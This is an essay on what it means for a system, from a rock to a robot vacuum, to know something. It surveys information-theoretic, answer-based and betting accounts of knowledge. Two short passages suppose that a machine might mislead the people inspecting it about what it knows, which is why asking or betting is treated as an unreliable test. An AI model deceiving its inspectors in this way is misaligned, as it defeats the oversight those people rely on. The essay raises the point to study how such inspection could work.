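# Defining knowledge by answers, bets and probabilities

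## The question: when does a system know something?

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has mostly dealt with what it takes for a person to know something. People also say that dogs, chess programs and robots know things, and it is far from obvious what makes such statements true. Some definitions of knowledge depend on how a system's internal physical state varies with the state of the world. Others depend on how the system responds to a question or a bet, or on how probable it takes a claim to be.

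The question concerns knowledge that something is so, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls propositional knowledge. This differs from acquaintance, since Susan can know that Alyssa is a musician without knowing Alyssa. A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, and to believe it is to take it to be true. Belief also comes in degrees, and a credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

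A belief counts as knowledge only if it is true and the believer did not hit on the truth by luck. In an example from the Buddhist philosophical tradition, thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk towards it, and happen to find water under a rock at that spot. Their belief that water was there was true, and they had a decent reason for it, but it seems wrong to say that they knew. Cases like this refuted the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement.

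### Flint's question

Most of that debate assumes a subject who has beliefs. Flint (2021) started from physics instead in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on AI and epistemology. He asked what it would mean to claim that knowledge is accumulating in one part of a closed physical system, and how anyone could test that claim.

The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), uses the example of a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside it. The tester has no hint about where in the container the knowers are or what code they use. Flint says a good definition must not treat "agent" or "computer" as basic notions, though it may define them along the way. It should also cover anything that steers the future towards a goal, since he suspects that nothing can do so without knowledge of its surroundings.

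Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that an inspector could apply to a machine's inner workings, because machine learning produces programs that their makers understand poorly. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might want to switch it off if they found that it had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. Asking the robot what it knew would not be a reliable test if it had a motive to mislead.

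Resemblance is the obvious test for knowledge, but it fails for a map stored in a computer. A paper map looks more like the coast as the mapmaker fills it in, while the same map in memory is a string of zeros and ones that looks nothing like a coast. Someone who could read either version would be less uncertain about the coastline, and information theory has a measure for that reduction in uncertainty.

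### Entropy and mutual information

Let X be something that could turn out in several ways, such as the place of an object in the container, and let p(x) be the probability of each outcome x. The entropy of X, in bits, measures the uncertainty about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum is over all outcomes. When all n outcomes are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ n, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which one is actual.

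Now let Y be the state of some other thing, such as a computer's memory. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has learned Y. The mutual information between the two is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose the object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, so that H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A computer scans the container with a camera and records the object's place without error. Reading the memory then leaves no uncertainty about the place, so H(X|Y) = 0 and the memory carries 3 − 0 = 3 bits about the object. If the computer recorded only which half of the container the object was in, four places would remain possible, so H(X|Y) would be 2 bits and the mutual information 1 bit. If it recorded the right place nine times in ten and otherwise picked one of the seven wrong places at random, the memory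 would carry about 2.25 bits.

Two features of mutual information matter for Flint's purpose. It does not depend on the code, because any scheme that gives each place its own memory state yields the same 3 bits. It also requires a probability distribution, which a single snapshot of the container cannot supply. To measure mutual information, a tester would have to set up the container many times with the object in different places and see how the memory's state varied with the object's place.

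Philosophers had used this quantity long before. In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske does the same calculation for an example in which one of eight employees draws an unpleasant job and a memo gives the employer the name. He subtracts H(X|Y), which he calls equivocation, from the information that the draw generates. He also points out that the result is an average for the whole channel between the employees and their employer, and does not determine what a particular memo conveys or how many bits are enough for knowing.

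### Why information is not enough

Flint objects that mutual information is found nearly everywhere. Light from the object reaches the computer's case as well as its camera. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond in the case's surface, and where it does so depends on where the object is. Over time the case, like every other surface with a line of sight to the object, accumulates information about the object's position. If mutual information is knowledge, the case knows where the object is as well as the computer does. By the same reasoning, a rock orbiting the Earth accumulates a great deal of knowledge about human affairs.

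Probably no practical measurement could recover anything from the marks on the case, but what counts as practical depends on a reader's instruments and patience, and Flint wanted to do without a reader. He tried to base the distinction on physics instead. The electrons in a computer's memory cells can be arranged in countless ways, but these arrangements fall into two groups, "high" and "low", and someone who knows only which group each cell is in can predict what the computer will do next. Flint calls such a grouping a digital abstraction layer. Stray marks on a metal case don't form one, so he proposed counting only information that a digital layer holds.

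This deals with the case and the rock, but not with a video camera. A digital camera that records everything in front of it stores more information about its surroundings than a person who watches the same scene, forgets most of the detail and comes away understanding what happened. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in the series, gives a similar example with go-karts. One kart photographs the bend ahead, works out its shape and plans its steering. Another drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects and carries on. The second kart saves the data from its many sensors to a hard drive, so it has higher mutual information with the track than the first.

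The camera example is the more damaging of the two because processing data that a system already has can never increase its mutual information with the outside world. Turning a month of footage into a model of how a household behaves therefore counts as no gain, and if the system then deletes the footage, it usually counts as a loss. Yet building that model is the step that would alarm the owner of the vacuum cleaner. Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. In reply to a comment on the opening post, he wrote that he was looking for something both informative and ready for use in action.

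Flint's last attempt brought action into the definition. He proposed that a system might have knowledge to the extent that its performance has come to depend on the world being one way rather than another. If the planning kart is moved at the last moment from a right-hand bend to a left-hand one, it does worse than if it had approached the left-hand bend from the start, because it is already set up for a right-hand one. The blundering kart does equally badly either way. In the same post, Flint describes a computer that is about to send its only transmission to a satellite as "placing its bets" on the satellite's position. He gave up this definition too, because of the case of a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coast and then sinks before anybody uses it. No action ever depended on the map, but it seems wrong to deny that there was knowledge aboard.

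### Facts that could not have been otherwise

All these examples concern facts that could have been different. The object could have been somewhere else, and the bend could have gone left. Mathematical facts could not have been different, and this creates a problem for the information account that no choice of layers will solve.

Take the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and let T be its truth value. T could only ever have been "true", so the probability of "true" is 1 and

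H(T) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0.

The theorem is true in every run of the container, however many times we run it, so there is no uncertainty about T and H(T) = 0. H(T|Y) is also 0 for any Y, so I(T;Y) = 0 − 0 = 0, whether Y is a brick or the brain of a mathematician who has just proved the theorem. This result applies to one fixed theorem at a time. A machine can carry information about whether the number on a randomly drawn card is prime, because that varies from draw to draw.

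Dretske's own theory has the same consequence, though it deals with single signals rather than averages. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) defines knowledge as belief produced by information. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability of that fact is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given the receiver's prior knowledge alone. The second condition is needed because a signal that leaves the probability unchanged gives the receiver no information. But a theorem has probability 1 from the outset, so no signal can carry the information that it is true.

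Dretske's theory shares this oddity with Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap's, which was the first detailed account of the information in a statement. On their theory, a statement is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities, so a logical truth, which rules out none, carries no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* notes that many have found this consequence counterintuitive.

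If information is necessary for knowledge, and nothing carries information about a theorem, then nobody knows any theorem. One way to avoid this conclusion is to let the probabilities express ignorance. A student who has no idea whether a conjecture is true might give it a credence of 0.5, which makes its entropy 1 bit, and a proof then removes that bit. The arithmetic works, but the probabilities now describe the student's uncertainty rather than how often a physical system is in one state or another. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* proposes replacing Dretske's second condition with the requirement that the fact cannot be derived from the agent's existing stock of information. Both changes put an agent back in the definition, which Flint had hoped to avoid.

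### Answers and bets

Commenting on Flint's opening post, duck_master accepted a definition of knowledge that refers to an agent, but only for abstract facts such as theorems, which could not have been otherwise. For knowledge of the world, duck_master kept mutual information as the definition. On this view, a rock considered as a quantum object knows about human affairs, but considered as an ordinary object it knows only such things as its rough chemical make-up and its larger fractures. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view, and duck_master replied that a thing lacks knowledge of a particular fact whenever it has no relationship to that fact. This position is consistent, but it offers little help in deciding whether to worry about a vacuum cleaner.

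For abstract facts, duck_master proposed a quite different definition. An agent-like system (one whose behaviour makes sense in terms of beliefs and aims, whether or not it is a person) knows such a fact if it states the fact in response to a suitably phrased question, "and/or" if it would bet on the fact at long odds. Asked what 1 + 1 is, duck_master would answer "2", and would bet on it at perhaps 40 to 1 if an all-knowing being would settle the bet immediately. On a famous open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, duck_master would answer "I don't know" and would not bet nearly so confidently. duck_master admitted having almost no intuition about what it would take for a rock to know a theorem, but guessed that the rock would need a proof carved into it.

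A definition based on what a system would do if someone asked can credit it with knowledge that it never uses. The navigator of the doomed ship never acts on the map, but she would have told anyone who asked where the headland was, and she would have bet money on it. Flint agreed that bets are a good way to measure knowledge where they are available, though he would not trust them from a machine that might be deceiving its examiners.

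Much in the proposal is unsettled. A question can be so well phrased that it gives the answer away, and duck_master sets no figure for how long the odds must be. The "and/or" also runs together two tests that need not agree, since a person may state a theorem readily and still refuse to stake a month's wages on it. Pulling those tests apart, and adding the information account and the idea that credence is what matters underneath, gives four accounts of knowledge:

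- On the information account, a system knows about something to the extent that it carries mutual information with it.
- On the answering account, a system knows a fact if it gives the right answer when suitably asked.
- On the betting account, a system knows a fact if the fact is true and the system would bet on it at long odds.
- On the epistemic-probability account, knowing a fact is a matter of the probability that the system gives it, and answers and bets are only signs of that probability.

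## Knowledge as information, and the work of reading it out

Defenders of the information account can respond to Flint's rock and camera examples by holding that information becomes knowledge only when it serves a certain function in a system. Alternatively, they can accept that rocks know things and explain why that knowledge is so little use to anyone.

### Information that causes belief

Dretske took the first course, holding that information existed in the world long before there were minds to use it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in a wood, and starlight carries information about the chemistry of a star, whether or not anyone can interpret them. They do so because the tracks depend lawfully on the animals, and the starlight on the chemistry. Coincidence is not enough, so if D's phone just happens to ring whenever A dials B's number, the ringing carries no information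 about A.

To know something, a system must also believe it, and the information must cause that belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three more times. If that pattern convinces the host that the friend has arrived, the host knows it. If any knock would have convinced him, he doesn't know, since someone else could have been at the door. A rock has no beliefs, so on this theory it knows nothing, however much information it carries.

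Dretske had reasons for requiring that a signal raise the probability of a fact to 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could give each of two independent facts a probability of 0.91 but give both together only about 0.83, so it would carry each piece of information without carrying the pair. Similarly, if each copy of a message is faithful with probability 0.91, the chance that a copy of a copy is faithful at both steps is again about 0.83, so information would be lost along a chain even though every link had passed it on. There is also no natural place to set a lower threshold. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

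The philosopher Patrick Suppes objected in *Probability and Information* (1983) that some errors of observation cannot be eliminated, and that a proper theory of observation has to treat them as irreducibly random. If so, no signal ever meets Dretske's standard. Dretske had already addressed a similar worry, arguing that we calculate the information in a signal against background conditions that we take as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could in principle turn as soft as putty, but we ignore this possibility when working out what the needle shows. He conceded that the choice of background is partly pragmatic. Two people who disagree about which possibilities to ignore will therefore disagree about what information the needle carries, even if both have the physics right.

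The theory handles the video camera better. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see 28 people without believing that there are 28, because she has no time to count. Her experience contains the number, roughly as a photograph does, but she has not extracted it. For Dretske, extracting a piece of information means discarding the rest. A program that recognises the letter A has to discard the size, slant and colour of each example, and a machine that only passed on what it received would recognise nothing. The camera's larger store of detail therefore does not show that it knows more.

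To apply this to a robot vacuum cleaner, an inspector would first have to find the robot's beliefs. Dretske identifies beliefs with internal structures that have acquired, through learning, the role of carrying certain information. This gives the inspector something to look for, but it is far from a test for beliefs.

### Letting rocks know things

The AI researcher Abram Demski argued for the second course in a reply to Flint. He proposed starting with very basic definitions, such as "knowledge is just mutual information", and building up to the complicated kinds later. He argued that people describe a car in objective terms so that others who see it from a different side can translate the description into their own experience. A good objective picture should therefore accommodate as many points of view as possible, including that of any physical object. In this sense, an object "experiences"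 an event if it comes to have mutual information with the event. Demski wanted a boundary wide enough to be sure of excluding nobody who matters, and was not claiming that screws and rocks are conscious in any meaningful sense.

The richer notions of know-how, learning and accessibility come afterwards. A screw has a kind of know-how, because it fits threaded holes of the right size and moves inwards when turned one way. An object learns, relative to some goal, if experience tends to increase the range of situations in which it achieves that goal. Information is accessible, relative to the same goal, if gaining it helps the object achieve that goal. An event that slightly rearranges a sleeping person's cells creates mutual information between the event and the person, but if the person never notices the change, the information is not accessible relative to any goal that matters to their learning.

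Flint liked the approach but asked what a goal was. He too had come to think that knowledge has to do with usefulness for some purpose. Demski admitted that his definition of learning was mathematically vague. His first step is easy because it postpones the hard part, defining a goal, and everything that distinguishes the vacuum cleaner from a rock now depends on that definition.

The commenter duck_master made the rock less strange by appealing only to the level of detail at which someone examines it, not to goals. Replying to Flint, duck_master added that the coarser description throws away all information except what is "useful at a distance". Some mathematics supports the idea that one level of detail can be less arbitrary than another. *The Telephone Theorem* considers a message that passes through many hands, as in the party game. At each step, the mutual information with the original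 message can only fall or stay the same, and since it can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off. After many steps, the information that remains is what almost every step passes on almost perfectly. Information about the big fractures in a rock survives this kind of relay, unlike information about the state of one electron. But the argument only picks out information that lasts, which includes unwatched footage on a hard drive.

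### Imprints and noise

Another commenter doubted that the rock and the computer's case carry much information, using an analogy with the one-time pad, a method of encryption. Let A be one bit of a message and B a random bit, and let C be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. When B is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is C, whatever A is. Hence I(C;A) = 0, and someone who intercepts C learns nothing about the message. The marks that light leaves on a metal case depend on many things besides the object in the container. If we are uncertain about those other influences, they hide the object's position as the pad hides the message.

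The noise B hides A completely only if B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If B is 0 six times in ten, C matches A six times in ten and carries only about 0.029 bits of information about A. But a surface has room for a vast number of such marks, and a majority vote over 101 of them, each with independent noise, would recover A about 98% of the time.

The example also shows that what a reader can learn from B depends on what else the reader knows. Anyone who has both B and C can work out A exactly. The commenter accepted this and said that something that knew more about the other influences would be right to treat the imprints of light as accumulating knowledge, as happens with photographic film. The same is true when Flint's procedure sets up the container many times. A tester who restores every atom apart from those in the object to the same starting position will find plenty of information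 in the case, but less if the air and temperature are allowed to vary. The probabilities in the formula depend on what the tester holds fixed, so mutual information is not quite as independent of an observer as Flint had hoped.

### How much effort is allowed?

If a definition of knowledge needs an observer, it can specify which one. A commenter named Lorenzo proposed that the knowledge about X in a region is the number of yes-or-no questions about X that a "blank" observer, one with no previous exposure to X, could confidently answer given access to the region. He then added a limit on the observer's effort. With that limit, the rock holds very little knowledge about human affairs, because reading them from its surface would take more work than any sensible limit allows.

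Counting the questions an observer can answer needs care because a single measurement can settle endlessly many. An apple that weighs less than 10 kg, for example, also weighs less than 10.1 kg and less than 10.2 kg. Lorenzo suggested grouping such questions into classes. The observer must also know something already, since a chemistry textbook is no help to someone who cannot read. Lorenzo applied his definition oddly when he said the camera has no knowledge because it cannot answer questions. Under that definition, the observer answers the questions, and an observer with a month of recordings could answer many.

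Flint thought the effort limit was "really spot on", and used four sources of chemical knowledge to show why: a textbook, the journal papers from which someone could in principle work out everything in the textbook, the raw data behind the papers, and a laboratory with the apparatus and materials to repeat the experiments. A person could answer more questions with each successive source, since the laboratory can yield all the data and more, but answering them would also take more effort. The laboratory therefore holds the most knowledge if effort is unlimited, but the textbook holds the most for a student with one evening.

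Flint added that the questions are not equally valuable. The apparatus makes it easy to find how far apart two flasks are. A chemist is more likely to want to know which series of reactions will make a certain molecule, and finding that answer takes much less effort with the textbook. He asked Lorenzo how to define both effort and this kind of usefulness.

In a later comment, duck_master proposed defining knowledge by simplicity instead of effort. A thing knows a fact if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of it, and the knowledge is actionable if the representation is simple enough for an agent to act on easily. By this definition, a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes (scrambled codes that are easy to produce and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse) would have knowledge of the world that nobody could use. But simplicity is a poor guide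 to usefulness, as Flint's reply shows. A piece of wood carved with the moon's position night after night is very simple, but it is less useful than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics stored in a complicated computer file.

### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave the effort limit a precise form. Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reader is able to use. Each method f takes an observation x and gives a probability to every possible value of Y, the thing that the reader wants to predict. Write f[x](y) for the probability that it gives to the value y that turns out to be correct. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best method available:

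H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

(Strictly, this is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no single best method.) A method that gave the truth probability 1 scores 0 bits of surprise, and one that gave it ½ scores 1 bit. Predictive V-information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this score, compared with seeing nothing (∅):

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

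If V contains every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V it can give much less. In the one-time pad example, imagine a reader who has a sheet with both C and B on it but can use only methods that look at one symbol. Either symbol alone leaves A at 50:50, so the V-information is 0 bits, although the mutual information between the sheet and A is 1 bit. If somebody then combines the two symbols and adds the result to the sheet, the same reader can predict A perfectly and the V-information rises to 1 bit, even though no outside information was added.

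Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted military messages. In ordinary information theory, the encrypted messages carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For a reader whose methods work on plain language, the V-information is close to zero until someone breaks the code. V-information is also asymmetric, unlike mutual information. Some functions are easy to compute but, as cryptographers assume, too hard to reverse, so an input can be very informative about its output while the output is almost useless for recovering the input.

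This removes the worst problem with Flint's camera. Turning a month of footage into a model of how a household behaves can increase V-information about the household, even if the machine then deletes the footage. There are two ways to describe this, and both give the same numbers. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any, which preserves the old rule that processing cannot increase mutual information.

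Like mutual information, V-information is an average over many observations. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which compares how well a model predicts one outcome with and without the input. This figure can be negative. If a model gives rain a probability of ½ without a forecast and ¼ with it, and it rains, the figure is −1 bit.

The choice of V remains open, and it can change the result. If V is very broad, the rock again counts as containing a lot of information. If V contains only the methods that a human inspector can use, a vacuum cleaner that relies on a model of human psychology every day might score zero because it stores the model in a form the inspector can't read. For Flint's purpose, a better choice would be the computations that the machine can perform on its own memory, though an inspector who could list those would already understand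 the machine fairly well.

### Structure and noise

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a limited observer can learn from what will always look random to it. The paper starts with cases that ordinary information theory handles badly. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information. The game-playing program AlphaZero used no human games, only the rules and a learning procedure, both of which take little space to write down. By the usual measures it gained almost no information, yet it ended up with a large network that played better than any human.

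Their remedy uses the length of a description. Suppose we want to describe a body of data D in as few bits as possible, using a program P that must run within a time limit T. The total has two parts, which *Compositional Objectives* (2026) writes compactly:

MDL_T(D) = the minimum, over all permitted P, of { length of P + average of −log₂ p_P(D) }

Here p_P(D) is the probability that the program assigns to the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure an observer with that much time could learn. The remaining bits, which still look like noise to that observer, are the time-bounded entropy. For example, a good pseudorandom generator turns a short secret seed into a long string in which no efficient method can find a pattern. An observer with unlimited time could describe the string by giving the generator and the seed, but for an observer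 with a realistic time limit, the string is nearly all entropy.

Flint assumed that a string describing the laws of physics would be hard to compress, as a random string is, and asked another commenter what makes the physics string a source of power over the world. Epiplexity partly answers his question, because random data contain nothing for a learner to extract. But Finzi and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

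Epiplexity in this sense is also a property of data, whereas the original question was about the system that has learned from them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines a version for agents as the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the underlying structure of its environment. Because this measure counts only information about structure, a recorder doesn't score higher for every speck of dust it films. But the researcher has to specify beforehand what counts as structure, and when that isn't possible, the paper uses description length instead.

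### The waterfall test

With a clever enough reading scheme, we can find almost anything in almost any object. Philosophers including Hilary Putnam and John Searle have used this to argue that what a computation means depends on an observer. A waterfall, for example, turns each of its possible initial states into a final state. By labelling these states suitably, we can match this process to the steps of a chess program, or of a program that factors numbers, and on this argument the waterfall then plays chess as truly as any computer does.

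Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks what would happen if someone tried to use the waterfall to win at chess. They would need one procedure to turn a chess position into an initial state of the water, and another to read a good move from the final state. Those procedures would almost certainly have to do all the work of choosing the move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that needs similar time and memory but no waterfall. He has no proof, but it is hard to imagine how the water could help.

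The same test works for knowledge. If the decoder could answer just as well without the object, the object contributes nothing. A list of which numbers are even adds nothing for a decoder that can check the last digit, but a list of the prime factors of very large numbers adds a lot, because no one has found a fast way to factor them. For the test to mean anything, the decoder must be too weak to answer alone. Aaronson points out that computer scientists face the same difficulty in identifying the hardest problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time. If the procedure that translates one problem into another may take that long, it can solve the first problem and ignore the second, so every problem counts as the hardest. Computer scientists avoid this by limiting the procedure to very little memory.

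Usable information lets us write the test as a subtraction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of this measure, which counts only what a source adds to what the reader already has. Here, the reader already has the question. If the reader can find the answer from the question alone, using its own methods, the waterfall has no uncertainty left to remove and contributes 0 bits.

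The orbiting rock passes this test, however, so only the limit on effort excludes it. No decoder could work out on its own what happened on Earth last week, so if one managed to read the events from the rock's surface, the information would have come from the rock.

### Theorems drawn at random

The information account gave every system 0 bits about any fixed theorem, since the theorem's truth value never varies. Its defenders can let the question vary instead. Choose a large family of yes-or-no questions in mathematics, half of which have the answer yes, and draw one at random. The correct answer now has an entropy of 1 bit. Put the question to a system that is right 90% of the time and makes the two kinds of mistake equally often. Once we have heard its answer, the remaining uncertainty is

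−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits,

so the system's answers carry 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per question. A mathematician who is always right scores 1 bit and a brick scores 0, which is the distinction that the account could not make before.

The figure depends on the family of questions as much as on the system. If only one question in ten has the answer yes, and the system still gets 90% of each kind right, its answers now carry about 0.211 bits. Another system could get 90% of the same family right by always saying no, and its answers would carry no information. No single family is the right one to use, and as Aaronson notes, the same question can belong to both a hard family and an easy one. A good average also doesn't establish that the system knows a particular theorem, because that theorem may be among the 10% it gets wrong.

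Mutual information also ignores which answer is true. A machine that gets every yes-or-no question wrong still provides a full bit per question, because we can reverse its answers to get the right ones. It would be strange to say that this machine knows mathematics perfectly, so anyone defending the definition has to add that the answers must be correct as given.

The information account now contains a good deal taken from the answering account. Lorenzo counts questions, anyone who calculates V-information must first choose what the reader is to predict, and the measure for theorems needs somebody to ask about them. But on the repaired information account, a closed book holds knowledge if a reader with the stated abilities could get the answers out of it, whereas on the answering account the system has to give the answer itself.

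## Knowledge as what a system answers when asked

On the answering account, a system's answers to questions determine what it knows. Its internal format matters only where it affects those answers. Computer scientists arrived at this view in the 1980s for practical reasons, while designing programs that had to store and use facts.

### ASK and TELL

A knowledge base is a store of facts that a program can consult. In the early 1980s, researchers disagreed about how to structure one. Brachman, Fikes and Levesque avoided part of the dispute in *Krypton* by defining their system by its function instead of its structure. Levesque (1984), in *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation*, extended this approach to any knowledge base, using two operations. TELL adds a fact, and ASK asks a question. Two knowledge bases have the same knowledge if they would return the same answers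 whatever anyone told or asked them, even if one stores it as a diagram and the other as a list of sentences.

Suppose we TELL a knowledge base that a harbour has two channels and that at least one of them is deep. If we ASK whether the north channel is deep, it should answer that it doesn't know, because neither "yes" nor "no" follows from what we told it. Levesque also allowed questions about the knowledge base's own knowledge. We can ASK whether there is a deep channel that it does not know to be deep, and the answer is yes. The knowledge base has to infer this answer, because we never told it that sentence.

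ASK covers everything that follows logically from the stored facts. If we TELL a knowledge base the axioms of arithmetic, ASK should return "yes" for every theorem that follows from them, including those no mathematician has yet proved. This is logical omniscience, the unrealistic consequence that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. It is harmless in a specification of the ideal answers. But Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can always determine whether a statement follows from others, so no real system can give all of those answers.

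### Knowledge algorithms

The standard logic of knowledge has the same problem. It starts from an agent's local state, which is the agent's entire own condition, such as the contents of a computer's memory. The agent considers possible every state of the world compatible with its local state, and it knows whatever is true in all of them. So if a computer's memory reads "place 3", and it reads that only when the object is in place 3, the computer knows where the object is. This is close to the information account, and Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* connects it with an older approach that identifies knowledge with the information carried by a machine's state.

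A theorem is true in every possible state, so by this definition every agent, and even a brick, knows every theorem. Under the mutual information definition, they all have 0 bits of knowledge about any theorem, so neither definition distinguishes a mathematician from a brick.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, point out that this is often harmless, because the designer of a system is the one who ascribes the knowledge and nobody assumes that the agents compute it. For cases where the computing matters, they gave each agent a knowledge algorithm, A. It takes a statement φ and the agent's local state, and it returns Yes, No or "?". There are now two kinds of knowledge:

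- Kφ (implicit knowledge): φ is true in every state of the world that the agent considers possible.
- Xφ (explicit knowledge): A returns Yes when given φ.

Code-breaking shows why both are useful. Suppose an eavesdropper has intercepted a locked message and a second locked message that contains the key to the first. The eavesdropper implicitly knows that the secret is among the intercepted material, since the messages they hold determine this. A simple knowledge algorithm tries to extract the secret by opening whatever it has keys for, adding any keys it finds, and trying again. Without the key to the second message, it can open neither and returns "?". If the eavesdropper obtains that key, the algorithm opens the second message, uses the key inside to open the first, and returns Yes. Pucella notes that a security engineer may want to use both notions in one sentence, as in "Alice implicitly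 knows that the eavesdropper cannot explicitly know the secret."

Nothing so far requires the answers to be right. An agent whose algorithm always returns Yes would explicitly "know" every falsehood. A knowledge algorithm is sound if it returns Yes only when Kφ holds and No only when Kφ does not hold. No therefore means that the agent doesn't know φ, which is weaker than saying that φ is false. A sound algorithm may also return "?", and one that always does so is still sound but gives the agent no explicit knowledge. Pucella concedes that, without soundness, these algorithms arguably provide belief rather than knowledge.

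Even with this addition, the definition requires very little. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare it with three other remedies. The simplest is to list the sentences the agent knows. Another is to require that the agent be aware of a statement before it can know it, and the last is to let the agent consider "impossible worlds" in which logic fails. For any finite list of sentences, however odd, all four methods can describe an agent that knows exactly those sentences, provided the model is allowed to leave the agent with no genuinely possible worlds. The proof for algorithmic knowledge is almost immediate, since we can use an algorithm that returns Yes for the sentences on the list and for nothing else.

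Aaronson dismisses the bare list as a solution because it doesn't help explain how or why anyone knows things. The same objection applies to an unrestricted knowledge algorithm, but the account becomes informative once we say which algorithm the agent has, how long it takes and how often it is wrong.

### A test that is sometimes wrong

Many useful algorithms do make mistakes. In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) extended the theory to algorithms that make random choices. One of their examples is a test for prime numbers that Michael Rabin published in 1980. Alice wants to know whether a large number n is prime. She picks a smaller number a at random and does a quick calculation with n and a that gives 0 or 1. The result is always 0 if n is prime, but if n is composite (a product of smaller numbers), the result is 1 for at least half of the possible choices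 of a.

Alice's algorithm returns No if the result is 1 and Yes if it is 0. A No is always right, because a prime never gives 1, but a Yes may be wrong, because a composite number gives 0 for up to half of the choices. The algorithm is therefore not sound, but Alice can reduce the chance of error as far as she likes by repeating the test. The chance that a composite number passes ten independent runs is at most 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

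It is tempting to conclude that a number which passes ten times is almost certainly prime. Halpern and Pucella show that this does not follow. What a Yes provides is evidence, which they measure by comparing how likely a Yes would be if n were prime with how likely it would be if n were composite. Let q be the probability of a Yes for a composite number, which is at most ½ for one run. The weight of evidence for "prime" is

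1 / (1 + q) ≥ 1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3.

After ten runs the weight is at least 0.999, but the probability that n is prime also depends on how likely n was to be prime beforehand. Suppose Alice drew n from a batch in which one number in a thousand is prime, and that each composite passes a single run exactly half the time. Out of every million such numbers, about 1,000 are prime and all of them pass ten runs, while about 976 of the 999,000 composites also pass. A number that has passed ten times is then only about 51% likely to be prime. Ten more runs would leave about one composite alongside the thousand primes, so a number that passed all twenty would be about 99.9% likely to be prime.

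Anyone who wants to say that Alice knows her number is prime can require a sound algorithm, but then no number of runs is enough. Or they can accept a small error rate, but then the same Yes may amount to knowledge for numbers from one source and be little better than a coin toss for numbers from another. They can't tell which case they are in from the answer alone.

An algorithm that uses randomness can still be sound. Halpern and Pucella also consider an eavesdropper who guesses keys at random. If messages have enough internal pattern for anyone to recognise a successful decryption, a wrong guess produces nothing, so it never leads to a false Yes. With 1,000 guesses at one key out of a million, their bound puts the chance of success below 0.2%. An eavesdropper who succeeds was lucky to find the key, but does not rely on luck in believing that it is the right one. The usual ban on lucky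 knowledge concerns only luck in believing.

### Yes, No and Not sure

The logician Rohit Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, argues that a theory of knowledge needs a way to measure what someone knows, and that adjusting a logic of ideal reasoners, as much of this work had done, does not provide one. He proposes measuring beliefs by an agent's choices, including what the agent chooses to say. An agent endorses a sentence if, when asked whether it is so, the agent chooses Yes from {Yes, No, Not sure}, and denies it by choosing No. An agent who chooses Not sure neither endorses nor denies the sentence, even if the agent would have guessed right.

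Parikh's account allows for the incomplete and incoherent beliefs that people actually have. Beliefs are incomplete if the person endorses some sentences but not another that follows from them, and incoherent if the person denies the one that follows. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a square whose side is two. The boy says the side should be four, though he can work out that a square of side four has an area of sixteen. After more questions, he agrees that the side should be the diagonal of the original square. Socrates concludes that the knowledge was in the boy all along. On Parikh's account, the boy's beliefs were incoherent and incomplete at first. Deduction taught him something, even though the conclusion was already implicit in what he knew, because he came to endorse a sentence he had not endorsed before.

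Parikh distinguishes two kinds of belief, because animals and small children have beliefs but do not answer questions. The first kind depends on plans. A dog digging for a bone has a plan that will succeed only if there is a bone there. An agent believes φ in this sense if φ is true in every situation worth considering in which its plan would work. Parikh observes that this makes creatures without language logically omniscient, at least within a single plan. By the same definition, the dog believes there are infinitely many primes, because that is true in every situation in which it finds its bone.

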